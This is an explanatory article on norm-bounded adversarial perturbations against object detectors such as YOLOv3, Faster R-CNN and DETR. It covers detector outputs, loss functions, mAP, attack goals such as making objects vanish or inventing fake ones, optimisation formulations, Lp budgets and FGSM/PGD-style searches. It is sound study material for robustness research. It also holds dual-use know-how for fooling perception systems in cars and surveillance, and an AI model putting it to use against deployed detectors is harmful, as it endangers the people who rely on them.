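# Norm-bounded adversarial perturbations for object detectors: the adversarial loss, the distance limit and the search

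## What an object detector outputs and how it can be made wrong

An object detector is a program, almost always a neural network, that takes an image and returns a list of the objects in it. Each entry has a rectangular box, a class label such as "person" or "stop sign", and a confidence score. Self-driving cars, surveillance systems and robots use detectors to locate things around them.

An adversarial perturbation δ is an array of small changes to the pixel values of an image x. An attacker computes δ so that the detector makes mistakes on x + δ that it does not make on x, and usually wants the changes to be too faint for a person to notice. Researchers first found such perturbations for image classifiers, which give a whole image a single label, and began adapting them to detectors in 2017. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness and Adversarial Training Strategies for Object Detection* (Winter,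 Martini and colleagues, 2026) reports that Dense Adversary Generation (DAG), one of the earliest detector attacks, took its method from the attacks on classifiers.

The attacker finds δ by solving an optimisation problem with two parts. The adversarial loss measures how wrong the detector's output is, and a constraint limits the size of δ, usually with an Lp norm such as the largest change to any single pixel value. The loss for a detector takes some care to write because the output is a set of boxes that varies in number from image to image and can be wrong in more than one way.

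### From pixels to a list of boxes

As an example, we can run YOLOv3 on a 416×416-pixel photograph of a person walking a dog. YOLOv3 dates from 2018 and is no longer close to the best detector, but Winter and colleagues note that it and Faster R-CNN are the two detectors that attack papers use most.

YOLOv3 divides the image into three grids of 13 × 13, 26 × 26 and 52 × 52 cells. Each cell predicts three boxes, which makes 10,647 candidate boxes. *Daedalus* (2019), a paper on attacking detectors, gives the same count. Larger images produce more candidates. *Uncertainty Estimation in One-Stage Object Detection* (2019) gives 120,960 for an image of 1024 × 1920 pixels.

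In *YOLOv3* (Redmon and Farhadi, 2018), each candidate from an 80-class detector is a row of 85 numbers: four for the box, one objectness score (the estimate that the box contains any object) and 80 class scores. The four box numbers adjust a template called an anchor box. If the template is p pixels wide and the network outputs t for the width, the candidate is p × e^t pixels wide. An output of t = 0 leaves the width unchanged, and t = 0.1 stretches a 116-pixel template to about 128 pixels.

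Nearly all of these candidates are useless, and the detector removes them in two steps. It first discards every candidate whose score is below a preset confidence threshold. Suppose eleven boxes remain, seven around the person and four around the dog. Non-maximum suppression (NMS) then removes the duplicates. It keeps the highest-scoring box, deletes any other box that overlaps it too much, and repeats this with the next-best remaining box until there are none left to check. Most implementations do this separately for each class. The final list has two entries, one person and one dog.

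"Overlaps too much" has an exact meaning here. The intersection over union (IoU) of two boxes is the area they share divided by the area they cover together:

IoU(A, B) = area(A ∩ B) / area(A ∪ B)

Two identical boxes have an IoU of 1, and two boxes that do not overlap have an IoU of 0. A box of 100 × 100 pixels and a copy of it shifted 20 pixels to the right share 8,000 pixels and together cover 12,000, so their IoU is 8,000 / 12,000, or 0.67. With a shift of 40 pixels, the IoU drops to 6,000 / 14,000, or 0.43.

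Thresholding and NMS both matter to an attacker. To hide the person, the attacker must push all seven boxes below the threshold. If only the winning box falls below it, NMS no longer deletes the other six, and the best of them takes its place. To invent an object, the attacker needs to raise only one spurious candidate out of more than ten thousand above the threshold, but it must be somewhere that no stronger box of the same class will suppress it.

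### One-stage, two-stage and transformer detectors

YOLOv3, SSD and RetinaNet are one-stage detectors, which produce boxes and classes together in a single pass through the network. A two-stage detector such as Faster R-CNN first uses a region proposal network (RPN) to suggest regions that may hold objects, then classifies each region and refines its box. Some attacks target the RPN. Chow, Liu and colleagues (2020) point out in *Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens* that these attacks cannot run directly on a one-stage detector, which has no RPN.

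*End-to-End Object Detection with Transformers* (Carion, Massa and colleagues, 2020) introduced DETR, short for "detection transformer", a detector that does not use NMS. DETR has a fixed number of output slots, set well above the number of objects in a typical image. (Images in COCO, the standard dataset, contain seven objects on average.) Each slot outputs one box and one set of class probabilities, and the classes include "no object" for slots that detect no object.

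DETR learns to avoid duplicates during training. For every training image, the Hungarian algorithm pairs slots with true objects one to one, choosing the pairing with the lowest total cost. The cost of a pair is low when the slot gives the right class a high probability and its box lies close to the true box. If two slots both draw a good box around the dog, only one can be paired with it. The training loss penalises the other for reporting a dog, because its correct answer is now "no object". Self-attention, a type of network layer in which each slot's output depends on all the others, lets the slots coordinate. *Rethinking Transformer-based Set Prediction for Object Detection* (2020) credits this layer with learning to remove duplicates.

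Most detectors built on convolutional networks still rely on non-maximum suppression (NMS), according to *Ultralytics YOLO26* (Jocher, Qiu and colleagues, 2026). By default, YOLO26 itself uses one-to-one matching and returns at most 300 boxes without NMS. The same network can instead output 8,400 candidates and filter them with NMS, which is slower but usually slightly more accurate. Each candidate has four box values and a score per class, but no separate objectness score. DETR has no objectness score either, so an adversarial loss that uses objectness has to be rewritten for these detectors, typically to use the class scores.

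### The training loss

During training, the developer adjusts the network's weights to make a loss function small. For detectors this function is usually a sum of three terms:

L = L_obj + L_loc + L_cls

The terms stand for objectness, localisation and classification. Developers often weight each term, and the exact formulas vary between detectors. The formulas below are the common versions that Winter and colleagues give.

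The objectness term runs over all N candidates:

L_obj = − Σᵢ [ yᵢ log oᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − oᵢ) ]

Here oᵢ is the objectness score of candidate i, and yᵢ is 1 if the training procedure assigned a true object to that candidate and 0 otherwise. When yᵢ is 1, a score of 0.9 adds 0.11 to the loss and a score of 0.1 adds 2.30.

The localisation term covers only the candidates with an assigned object. It compares the four numbers of the predicted box, b̂ᵢ, with those of the true box, bᵢ:

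L_loc = Σᵢ Σⱼ S(bᵢⱼ − b̂ᵢⱼ), where j runs over x, y, width and height

S(z) is 0.5z² when |z| is below 1 and |z| − 0.5 otherwise, which keeps one very bad box from dominating the loss. Some detectors instead use squared error or a loss based on IoU.

The classification term covers the same candidates. With pᵢ(cᵢ) for the probability that candidate i gives to the true class of its object, it is

L_cls = − Σᵢ log pᵢ(cᵢ)

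The loss terms apply to very different numbers of candidates. YOLOv3 assigns each true object to the one anchor box that overlaps it most. Redmon and Farhadi exclude from the loss any other candidate whose anchor overlaps an object by more than 0.5. The remaining candidates enter only the objectness term. So in the photograph of the person and the dog, two candidates enter all three terms, and almost all of the other 10,645 affect the loss only through their objectness scores.

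DETR's loss has two parts. The first, computed for every slot, is −log of the predicted probability of the slot's correct class, which for most slots is "no object". The second measures errors in the box and applies only to slots with a real object. Carion and colleagues divide the loss from empty slots by ten because there are so many of them.

An attacker who has the network can compute the same loss, but holds the weights fixed and changes the image.

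### Average precision and mAP

The usual accuracy score for detectors is mean average precision (mAP), and attack papers report how far an attack lowers it. The procedure below for computing mAP follows *TIDE* (Bolya, Foley and colleagues, 2020), a toolkit for diagnosing detector errors.

A detection counts as a true positive if it has the same class as a true object and their IoU exceeds a threshold, commonly 0.5. Each true object can match only one detection, so if several qualify, the one with the highest overlap is matched and the rest become false positives. The evaluator then pools the detections of one class from the whole dataset, sorts them by confidence, and works down the list. At each point, precision is the share of detections so far that are correct, and recall is the share of all true objects found so far.

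Suppose a small dataset contains four dogs, and the detector reports five:

| Confidence | Correct? | Precision so far | Recall so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | yes | 1/1 = 1.00 | 1/4 = 0.25 |
| 0.90 | yes | 2/2 = 1.00 | 2/4 = 0.50 |
| 0.80 | no | 2/3 = 0.67 | 2/4 = 0.50 |
| 0.60 | yes | 3/4 = 0.75 | 3/4 = 0.75 |
| 0.50 | no | 3/5 = 0.60 | 3/4 = 0.75 |

Average precision (AP) is the area under the curve of precision against recall, where the precision at each recall level is the best value achieved at that recall or any higher one. In this example, the precision is 1.00 up to a recall of 0.50, then 0.75 up to a recall of 0.75, then zero because the detector never finds the fourth dog. The area is 0.50 × 1.00 + 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.69. If the detector's AP for cats is 0.81, its mean average precision (mAP) over the two classes is 0.75.

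The IoU threshold greatly affects the result. The older Pascal VOC benchmark uses 0.5, whereas COCO averages over ten thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95. Redmon and Farhadi report that the same YOLOv3 model scores 57.9 on COCO at a threshold of 0.5 and 33.0 on the ten-threshold average. The names AP and mAP don't show which average is meant. Bolya and colleagues take the "mean" in mAP over classes, but Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks in Object Detection*, define it as a mean over IoU thresholds. *A Comprehensive Review of Modern Object Segmentation Approaches* (2023) notes that people often use AP and mAP interchangeably for COCO.

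Small changes to the dog example show how mAP responds to an attack. If a perturbation adds one false dog with a confidence of 0.99, AP falls from 0.69 to 0.48. If it instead removes the correct detection with a confidence of 0.60, AP falls to 0.50. These failures are very different but produce similar AP scores. A false dog with a confidence of 0.10 would not change AP, because it would rank below every correct detection.

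### Four ways to make a detector wrong

An untargeted attack on a classifier succeeds when the classifier's one label changes from right to wrong. A detector outputs a list of boxes, and no single test like this exists for a list. Bolya and colleagues distinguish six types of error: a good box with the wrong class, the right class with a poorly placed box, both faults at once, a duplicate, a box on empty background, and an object with no detection at all. They use IoU to separate these types. For instance, a box of the right class is poorly placed when its IoU with the true object is between 0.1 and 0.5, and it counts as background when its IoU is below 0.1.

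Attackers mostly pursue four goals. The table lists them with the success measures that Chow and colleagues use for TOG, a family of attacks with one version for each goal.

| Goal | Intended effect | Measure of success |
|---|---|---|
| Vanishing | The detector misses objects that are there | Share of originally detected objects that no box covers after the attack |
| Fabrication | The detector reports objects that are not there | Share of images with more boxes after the attack than before |
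| Mislabelling | The boxes stay in place but the class changes to one the attacker chose | Share of originally detected objects that keep a matching box and now have the chosen class |
| Untargeted | Any error at all | Fall in mAP |

Under these measures, an attack that erases three real objects and invents two false ones does not count as a successful fabrication, because the total number of boxes falls. A dog that the detector now labels a horse does not count as vanished, because a box still covers it.

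An untargeted attack can cause any of the other outcomes, and the attacker does not control which. In Chow and colleagues' untargeted attack on Faster R-CNN, the detector reported false objects in three of four sample images and found nothing in the fourth, a picture of two cats. The mAP score does not distinguish between the attack goals. On one version of YOLOv3, the vanishing, fabrication and mislabelling attacks each drove the AP of every class almost to zero.

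The same four categories are still in use. *Adversarial Attack and Disturbance Detection by Hadamard-Coded Output Representations for Object Detection* (2026) tests Faster R-CNN against all four on a dataset of driving scenes, where the fabrication attack lowered AP slightly less than the others. Some attacks fall outside these categories. Winter and colleagues list one that only shifts boxes away from their objects, and another that creates so many false boxes that NMS slows down.

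### What the attacker can see

An attacker's methods for pursuing any of these goals depend on their access to the detector. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the network's architecture and weights, so they can compute the gradient of a loss with respect to every pixel and use it to decide how to change each pixel to raise or lower that loss. In a black-box attack, the attacker can at most submit images and look at the results. Grey-box attacks fall in between, for example when the attacker knows the architecture but not the weights.

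Black-box attackers can have different amounts of access. *Out-of-the-box* (Navaratnarajah, Kelly and Chockler, 2025) treats attackers who get only the positions and labels of the boxes separately from those who also get confidence scores. With scores, an attacker can see from a drop from 0.9 to 0.7 that a change to the image helped, even though the box is still there. Without them, the list of boxes looks the same until the box disappears. An attacker with no useful access can also compute a perturbation on a surrogate model, a detector they do have, and hope that it works on the target.

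## Three ways to write the attacker's search as an optimisation problem

An attacker who can compute gradients wants a perturbation that is small and makes the detector wrong, but it is hard to achieve both. The attacker can minimise the size while requiring the attack to succeed, limit the size and maximise the detector's error, or optimise a sum of a size term and an error term. Work on detectors uses all three approaches, and some papers use two.

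### The three forms

In the smallest-perturbation form, the attacker looks for the least change that achieves the goal:

minimise ‖δ‖ₚ subject to: the output on x + δ meets the attack condition, and x + δ is a valid image

Here ‖δ‖ₚ is the Lp norm of the perturbation. The L∞ norm is the largest absolute change to any pixel value, the L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and the L1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes. In a valid image, every pixel value is within its allowed range, usually 0 to 1. The solution gives a distance for each image, which measures how hard that image is to attack.

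In the fixed-budget form, the attacker picks the budget ε first:

minimise L_adv(x + δ) subject to: ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε, and x + δ is a valid image

L_adv is the adversarial loss, defined here so that lower is better for the attacker. The solution is a perturbed image that may or may not fool the detector. Within the budget, a smaller perturbation earns no advantage over a larger one, so the search has no incentive to use less than the full budget. Dai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization*, observe that gradient searches push the changes in many pixels to +ε or −ε, which causes visible speckle. They keep the budget and add a penalty on the L∞ norm. On image classifiers with a budget of 16/255, the penalty improved a perceptual similarity score by 17% on average, and the attacks succeeded at least as often as before.

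In the weighted-sum form, the distance and the loss share one objective:

minimise c·‖δ‖² + L_adv(x + δ) subject to: x + δ is a valid image

*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) traces this form to Szegedy and colleagues, who used it because the smallest-perturbation problem is hard to solve directly. The attacker repeats the minimisation with different values of c, for instance by bisection, and keeps the smallest perturbation that works.

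Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) tried a weighted sum on the YOLO detector in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*. Their loss compared the network's output with a vector of near-zero values, which stands for "nothing detected". YOLO found the stop sign in 30% of their clean photographs and 6% of the attacked ones. An iterative fixed-budget attack reduced the detection rate to 0%, but Lu and colleagues note that the weighted sum generally makes smaller changes.

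The attacker can also adjust the weight during a single search. *PDPGD* (2021) treats the problem as a game in which one player changes δ to lower the weighted objective and the other changes the weight to raise it.

### One box, two pixels and the dual-norm rule

A toy example shows how the choice of norm affects the answer. Suppose an image has only two pixel values, and the detector gives box 1 a score of

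z₁ = 1.4 + 3δ₁ − 4δ₂

The detector reports the box while z₁ is above 0. The gradient of the score is (3, −4), so the attacker wants to lower the first pixel and raise the second.

Under an L∞ limit, both pixels can change by the full ε, which lowers the score by 3ε + 4ε = 7ε, so removing the box takes ε = 1.4/7 = 0.2. Under an L1 limit, the sizes of the two changes can add up to at most ε, so the attacker changes only the second pixel, where each unit lowers the score by 4. Removing the box then takes ε = 1.4/4 = 0.35. Under an L2 limit, the attacker does best by moving directly against the gradient, which has length 5, so removing the box takes ε = 1.4/5 = 0.28.

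| Limit on δ | Norm of the gradient | Smallest size | Perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | L1: 3 + 4 = 7 | 0.20 | (−0.2, 0.2) |
| L2 | L2: √(9 + 16) = 5 | 0.28 | (−0.168, 0.224) |
| L1 | L∞: max(3, 4) = 4 | 0.35 | (0, 0.35) |

The general rule for a linear score z with gradient g is

smallest ‖δ‖ₚ = z / ‖g‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1

The Lq norm is the dual of the Lp norm. L∞ and L1 are duals of each other, and L2 is its own dual. Dai and colleagues use the duality of L∞ and L1 to handle their penalty. Dual norms also appear in work on defence. In *Robust Linear Regression* (2023), an attack of radius r on a linear model adds r times the dual norm of the model's weights to the error.

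The rule explains why faint perturbations can have large effects. A 416 × 416 colour image has 519,168 pixel values. If each has a gradient of only 0.0001 in absolute value, changing them all by 1/255, a single brightness level, lowers the score by about 0.2, whereas changing one value across its entire range lowers it by 0.0001 at most.

The rule does not account for the limits on pixel values. If the second pixel in the toy image starts at 0.8, it can rise by only 0.2, so the L1 solution is not possible. The attacker must then also lower the first pixel by 0.2, which increases the L1 norm of the perturbation from 0.35 to 0.4.

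### When the three forms agree

Let V(ε) be the lowest adversarial loss that any perturbation within budget ε can reach. With z₁ as the loss and an L∞ limit, V(ε) = 1.4 − 7ε. The fixed-budget form gives V(ε) for one chosen ε. At ε = 0.1 the loss is 0.7 and the box remains, while at ε = 0.3 it is −0.7, lower than the attacker needs. The smallest-perturbation form gives the ε at which V(ε) reaches 0, which is 0.2.

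These two forms agree if the solver is exact and the loss is at or below 0 exactly when the attack succeeds. A fixed-budget attack then succeeds whenever ε is at least as large as the smallest successful perturbation. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) uses this relation to evaluate classifiers at every budget at once. It finds the smallest successful perturbation for each image, and the accuracy under attack at budget ε is the share of images that need more than ε. For example, if four images need changes of 1, 2, 5 and 9 brightness levels, the accuracy under attack at a budget of 4 is 50%.

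In practice, solvers are approximate. As Scionis and colleagues point out, the distance a solver returns is only an upper bound on the true minimum, so a weak solver makes a model look more robust than it is. Similarly, a failed fixed-budget attack is weak evidence of robustness, because a better search might have succeeded within the same budget.

Any δ that minimises the weighted sum also solves the fixed-budget form with the budget set to the size of δ, because a perturbation of that size or smaller with a lower loss would have given a lower sum. The converse can fail. If the attacker uses the plain L∞ norm in the sum for box 1, any weight above 7 leaves the image unchanged and any weight below 7 pushes the pixels to the edge of their range, so no weight singles out the answer of 0.2.

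The squared L2 norm works better here. Minimising c‖δ‖₂² + z₁ gives a perturbation of L2 size 5/(2c). With c = 20 the size is 0.125, and the detector still reports the box. With c = 5 the size is 0.5, which is more than necessary. Bisection settles near c = 8.9 and a size of 0.28, as the dual-norm rule predicts. For a real detector, the curve of loss against distance can still have parts that no value of c reaches.

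### Minimise or maximise?

Papers differ on the sign of the loss, but maximising L is the same as minimising −L. Nguyen and colleagues' survey defines an attack as minimising an adversarial loss. Its example of an untargeted attack maximises the detector's training loss, so the adversarial loss there is the training loss with its sign reversed. *LipSSD* (Lébé, Prudent and colleagues, 2026) writes the attack directly as a maximisation.

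The attacker maximises the training loss if its labels are the true objects, to move the output away from them, and minimises it if the labels describe the output the attacker wants. For example, lowering an objectness score from 0.9 to 0.1 raises the objectness loss from 0.11 to 2.30 if the label is the true 1, and lowers it from 2.30 to 0.11 if the label is the attacker's preferred 0.

The direction of the gradient step also depends on which class the loss uses. For a single step, Lu and colleagues add ε times the sign of the gradient when the loss uses the true class, and subtract it when the loss uses the class the attacker wants. With the wrong sign, the attack makes the detector more confident in the correct answer.

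### When has a set of boxes changed enough?

Nguyen and colleagues call an attack successful when f(x + δ) ≠ y, meaning that the output on the attacked image differs from the truth. This test suits a classifier, which outputs a single label, but a detector outputs box coordinates and confidence scores that can take almost any value. The predicted boxes rarely match the hand-drawn ones exactly, so the condition usually holds before the attacker changes the image, and the smallest successful perturbation is then zero.

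Chen, Monteuuis and Petit (2026), in *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, require the detector's output on the attacked image to differ from its output on the clean image. A zero perturbation cannot meet this condition, but read literally, it is met by any perturbation that moves one edge of one box by a tenth of a pixel. Chen and colleagues do specify, however, that they mean boxes that the attack removes or injects.

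The condition also cannot guide a gradient search. It is either true or false, and a tiny change to the image almost never switches it, so a function that represents it with the values 0 and 1 has zero gradient nearly everywhere. The attacker therefore needs a continuous substitute such as z₁, which falls a little with each good step even while the list of reported boxes stays the same.

Some papers use stricter conditions. Liao, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Fast Local Attack*, require that no originally detected object survives:

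t̂(x + δ) ∩ t̂(x) = ∅

where t̂ is the set of detected objects. This needs a rule for when two detections are the same object, because a slight shift of every box would otherwise be enough to empty the intersection. Liao and colleagues restate the condition as a change of class for every object in the original set. It places no limit on new false boxes.

*TOG* (Chow, Liu and colleagues, 2020), which introduced the attacks of that name, requires the output to equal a chosen set O* and to differ from the original output. For vanishing, O* is the empty set, so the condition is exact and easy to check. For mislabelling, O* contains the original boxes with new classes, so literal equality would require every coordinate to stay the same. For fabrication, *TOG* sets O* to the original detections, which makes the two written conditions contradict each other, and reverses the sign of the loss, so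 the attack moves the output away from O*.

The table applies three conditions to the photograph of a person and a dog. A detection survives if the new output contains a box of the same class with an IoU of at least 0.5.

| Output after the attack | Output differs | No original detection survives | Output is empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box edge moves by 0.1 pixel | yes | no | no |
| The person disappears and the dog stays | yes | no | no |
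| Both stay and 50 false boxes appear | yes | no | no |
| The person becomes a bear and the dog a horse | yes | yes | no |
| No boxes at all | yes | yes | yes |

The choice of condition greatly affects success rates. In a black-box experiment by Navaratnarajah and colleagues, one search method removed a prediction in 4.4% of cases but changed one in only 0.6%, with the same L2 limit for both goals.

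### A second box on the same object

In the toy example, removing box 1 does not have to remove the object. Suppose box 2 covers the same object and has a score of

z₂ = −0.1 − 2δ₁ − δ₂

On the clean image z₂ is below 0, so the detector does not report box 2. The L∞ solution for box 1, (−0.2, 0.2), lowers z₁ to 0 but raises z₂ to −0.1 + 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.1, so the detector now finds the object with box 2. The L2 solution also fails, but narrowly, with z₂ = 0.012. The L1 solution does not change the first pixel, and with it the detector happens to report neither box.

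A larger L∞ budget does not help the attacker if the loss counts only box 1. The best perturbation for that loss is always (−ε, ε), which gives z₁ = 1.4 − 7ε and z₂ = −0.1 + ε. The detector keeps box 1 at any budget below 0.2 and reports box 2 at any budget above 0.1, so it finds the object at every budget. Minimising the sum of the two scores, 1.3 + δ₁ − 5δ₂, does not help either, because it gives the same perturbation.

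The attacker has to require z₁ ≤ 0 and z₂ ≤ 0 separately. The smallest L∞ solution is then about (−0.164, 0.227), with a size of 0.227. To see that nothing smaller works, add 1.5 times the second score to the first:

z₁ + 1.5z₂ = 1.25 − 5.5δ₂

If both scores are at or below 0, this sum is too, so δ₂ must be at least 1.25/5.5 = 0.227. This bound again uses the dual-norm rule, applied to a weighted combination of the two boxes' scores.

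The same thing happens with real detectors. Liao and colleagues attacked CenterNet, which finds objects by scoring each point of a heatmap as a possible object centre. They changed the class of every detected centre point, but CenterNet still found some of the same objects because neighbouring points had become centres of the correct class. Their boxes were almost identical to the old ones.

Xie, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Attacking Important Pixels for Anchor-free Detectors*, saw this too, and found cases where the top and bottom halves of a person became two new detections. In both situations mAP barely fell. Almost all the points that took over had started just below the detection threshold, so Xie and colleagues lowered the cut-off for the points their attack must change. In the toy example, any cut-off below −0.1 would have included box 2 from the start.

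### Papers that state one problem and solve another

TOG runs a fixed-budget search, although Chow and colleagues present it as a search for the smallest perturbation. It uses projected gradient descent (PGD), which steps along the gradient and moves the result back inside the budget whenever it leaves. The L∞ budget is 0.031, or about 8/255, and the search takes up to ten steps of 0.008. It stops early if the attack reaches its goal, which avoids some distortion. Still, the first step alone changes nearly every pixel by 0.008, so the search cannot find a perturbation of 0.001 even if that would have been enough.

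Chen and colleagues also write down the smallest-perturbation problem and then run 40 steps of PGD with a budget of 16/255. Their attack reduced the mAP of one Faster R-CNN model from 30.2 to 0.18. This is clear evidence that the detector fails at 16/255, but it doesn't show how much smaller the budget could have been.

Pham, Vuong and colleagues (2024), in *Distortion-Aware Adversarial Attacks on Bounding Boxes of Object Detectors*, come somewhat closer to solving the problem they state. Their attack changes pixels inside the detected boxes to raise the training loss, and stops when it reaches a chosen level of distortion or a chosen success rate. Stopping as soon as the attack succeeds tends to keep the perturbation small, but no step of the algorithm reduces distortion already added, so the final distortion may not be the minimum.

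A budget in these papers is therefore a setting the researchers chose. Only a search that minimises the distance estimates how much change a detector can withstand.

### When the detector is not linear

The dual-norm rule is exact only for linear scores. For a real network, the gradient at x describes the score well near x and less well further away. Suppose that moving along the direction (−1, 1) by an amount t changes the score of box 1 to

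z₁ = 1.4 − 7t + 5t²

The gradient at the start is the same as before, so the rule again gives t = 0.2. This time the score at that point is 0.2, and the detector still reports the box. The attacker can recompute the slope there, which is −5, and move another 0.2/5 = 0.04, to t = 0.24. The score is now 0.008, and one more step brings it very close to 0 at t = 0.242.

DeepFool, an attack on classifiers, repeats linear steps like these. Xie and colleagues adapted it to CenterNet. In each round, their version adds up the scores of all the target points of one class, takes a linear step towards the nearest competing class, and drops the points that no longer count as detected. As in the two-box example, the sum can fall while one point's score rises. Repeating the process on the remaining points partly fixes this.

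The repeated steps lead to a nearby solution, but a smaller perturbation may exist in a direction the first gradient did not point towards. This problem is worse for detectors than for classifiers because new candidates can cross the threshold during the search.

### Many constraints at once

Solving the smallest-perturbation problem directly for a detector requires a constraint for every candidate box that could report the object. The best-developed method for such problems comes from semantic segmentation, where a network assigns a class to every pixel. In *Proximal Splitting Adversarial Attack for Semantic Segmentation*, Rony, Pesquet and Ben Ayed (2022) look for the smallest L∞ perturbation that makes the network misclassify the pixels. With one constraint per pixel, a 2048 × 1024 image produces more than two million constraints. They argue that bisection over a single penalty weight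 cannot handle so many.

The ALMA prox attack gives each constraint its own weight, called a multiplier. The idea comes from *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks* (2020), which updates the perturbation and a multiplier together. A multiplier grows while the network still classifies its pixel correctly and shrinks once the network misclassifies it. In the two-box example, the useful combination gave box 2 a weight 1.5 times that of box 1. Multipliers let the search find such ratios as it runs.

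Each iteration has two parts. The first is an ordinary gradient step on the weighted constraints, which makes more pixels wrong. The second, the proximal step, makes the perturbation smaller. It replaces δ with the valid perturbation p that minimises

½‖p − δ‖₂² + λ‖p‖∞

where λ is the step size. The first term keeps p close to δ, and the second penalises its largest entry. The solution cuts every entry of δ that is larger than some level β down to β, and a quick numerical search finds the best β. For δ = (−0.3, 0.2) and λ = 0.05, the best level is 0.25 and the result is (−0.25, 0.2). Only the largest change shrinks, which is what lowers the L∞ norm.

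Rony and colleagues count an attack as successful when 99% of the pixels are wrong, and their search gradually stops counting the hardest 1%. On street scenes from the Cityscapes dataset, their median perturbation for one standard network was 0.24/255. DAG, which adds up gradients until enough pixels change, needed about 6/255, and PGD with a binary search over the budget needed 17.75/255 with its better loss. These differences show how far a stated minimum can be from the true one. But a change of 0.24/255 is too small to store in an ordinary 8-bit image, since rounding would restore the original, and Rony and colleagues acknowledge that their attack does not produce valid 8-bit images.

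ALMA prox does much worse on networks trained to resist attacks. *Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models* (2023) compares it with APGD, a variant of projected gradient descent, on one such network. With changes of up to 32/255, APGD succeeded on every image, while ALMA prox failed on 77% of them despite running for more iterations. On an ordinary network, the two performed about equally well. The comparison uses ALMA prox's own 99% success rule, so different goals do not explain the gap.

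There appears to be no published test of ALMA prox on object detectors. A detector should be easier in one respect, since YOLOv3's 10,647 candidates are far fewer than two million pixels. The constraints for a vanishing attack are also simple, because every candidate must score below the confidence threshold. But the 99% rule would have to be dropped, because 1% of 10,647 candidates is 106 boxes, more than enough to report every object in a typical photograph.

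## Distance functions, budgets and steps that stay inside them

A budget of 1 allows different changes under different norms. With pixel values between 0 and 1, an L∞ budget of 1 lets the attacker replace the image with any other image. An L2 budget of 1 lets the attacker change one pixel value from 0 to 1, or change 65,025 values by one grey level (1/255) each. The attacker therefore has to choose the norm and the budget together. The norm also affects how the search should step.

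### Four norms for one image

The perturbation δ has entries δ₁ to δₙ, one for each colour channel of each pixel. Besides the L1, L2 and L∞ norms, attackers measure the size of δ with L0, which counts its nonzero entries. L0 is not strictly a norm, because doubling δ does not double L0. Some papers count changed pixels instead of changed entries, which can reduce the L0 figure to as little as a third for the same perturbation.

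The table gives the size of three perturbations of a 416×416 colour image, which has 519,168 values.

| Perturbation | L0 | L1 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every value changes by 8/255 | 519,168 | 16,288 | 22.6 | 0.031 |
| 511 values change by 1 | 511 | 511 | 22.6 | 1 |
| One value changes by 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The first two perturbations have the same L2 norm but look very different. One is faint noise over the whole picture, and the other could be about 170 black pixels turned white.

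As the two-pixel example showed, an L∞ limit favours changing almost every value by the full ε, an L1 limit favours changing only the most sensitive values, and an L2 limit favours changing the sensitive values more than the others. An L0 limit restricts only how many values change, so each changed value can move across its whole range.

Winter and colleagues describe the L∞ limit as the most common choice. Any perturbation within an L∞ budget of ε has an L2 norm of at most ε√n, so a detector that withstood every perturbation with an L2 norm of up to 22.6 would also withstand every perturbation within the L∞ budget of 8/255 on this image. The reverse does not hold, because the 511 large changes in the table are far outside the L∞ budget.

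### Budgets depend on the resolution

The factor √n grows with image size. At 416×416 pixels it is 720.5, so an L∞ budget of 8/255 allows an L2 norm of up to 22.6. At 1024×1024 it is 1,773.6, and the same budget allows up to 55.6.

An L2 budget, by contrast, allows less change per value as the image grows. Lébé and colleagues use L2 budgets to test SSD because they designed their defence around that norm. The table converts some L2 budgets, including several of theirs, to the change per value that would result if the attacker spread the perturbation evenly.

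| Image size | L2 budget | Even change per value, in grey levels |
|---|---|---|
| 300×300 | 2 | 0.98 |
| 300×300 | 3 | 1.47 |
| 300×300 | 5 | 2.45 |
| 1024×1024 | 1 | 0.14 |
| 1024×1024 | 3 | 0.43 |

An L2 budget of 3 allows more than three times as much average change on the small images as on the 1024×1024 ones. The larger images would need a budget of about 10.2 to allow the same average change.

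These small budgets can still greatly reduce a detector's accuracy. On KITTI, a dataset of driving scenes that Lébé and colleagues resized to 1024×1024, an L2 budget of 1 lowered the mAP of an ordinary SSD detector from 79.8 to 27.5 at an IoU threshold of 0.5, and a budget of 3 lowered it to 7.0. A budget of 1 spread evenly changes each value by 0.14 grey levels, which would not survive rounding to 8 bits, but the attacker could instead change about 2% of the values by one full grey level.

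### Pixel values have limits too

With an L∞ budget of ε, each change δᵢ must also keep xᵢ + δᵢ between 0 and 1 for the image to be valid, so δᵢ must lie between max(−ε, −xᵢ) and min(ε, 1 − xᵢ). With a budget of 8 grey levels, a value of 250 out of 255 can fall by 8 but rise by only 5. In an overexposed sky where every value is 255, the attacker can only darken pixels.

### A single step: the fast gradient sign method

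Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which uses the whole budget in one step. For an adversarial loss that the attacker minimises, the perturbation is

δ = −ε · sign(∇ₓ L_adv(x))

The sign function replaces each entry of the gradient with +1, −1 or 0. Every value with a non-zero gradient therefore moves by exactly ε, however large or small its gradient is.

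FGSM approximates the loss as linear around x and takes the best L∞-bounded step for that approximation, which is the same step the dual-norm rule gives. For a linear model, the step is exact. On a logistic regression model that classifies handwritten digits as 3s or 7s, FGSM with ε = 0.25 raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%.

Random noise of the same size changes the score much less. In the earlier example of 519,168 values with a gradient of 0.0001 each, a sign step of one grey level lowered the score by about 0.2. If the attacker picks the signs at random, most of the changes cancel out, and the score typically moves by about 0.0003 in either direction. The sign step's effect is larger by a factor of √n, or about 720, where n is the number of values.

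In *Robust Adversarial Perturbation on Deep Proposal-based Models*, Li, Tian and colleagues (2018) compared Gaussian noise with their gradient-based attack, R-AP, on one Faster R-CNN model. The model's mAP at an IoU threshold of 0.5 fell from 59.2 to 58.7 with noise and to 5.1 with R-AP.

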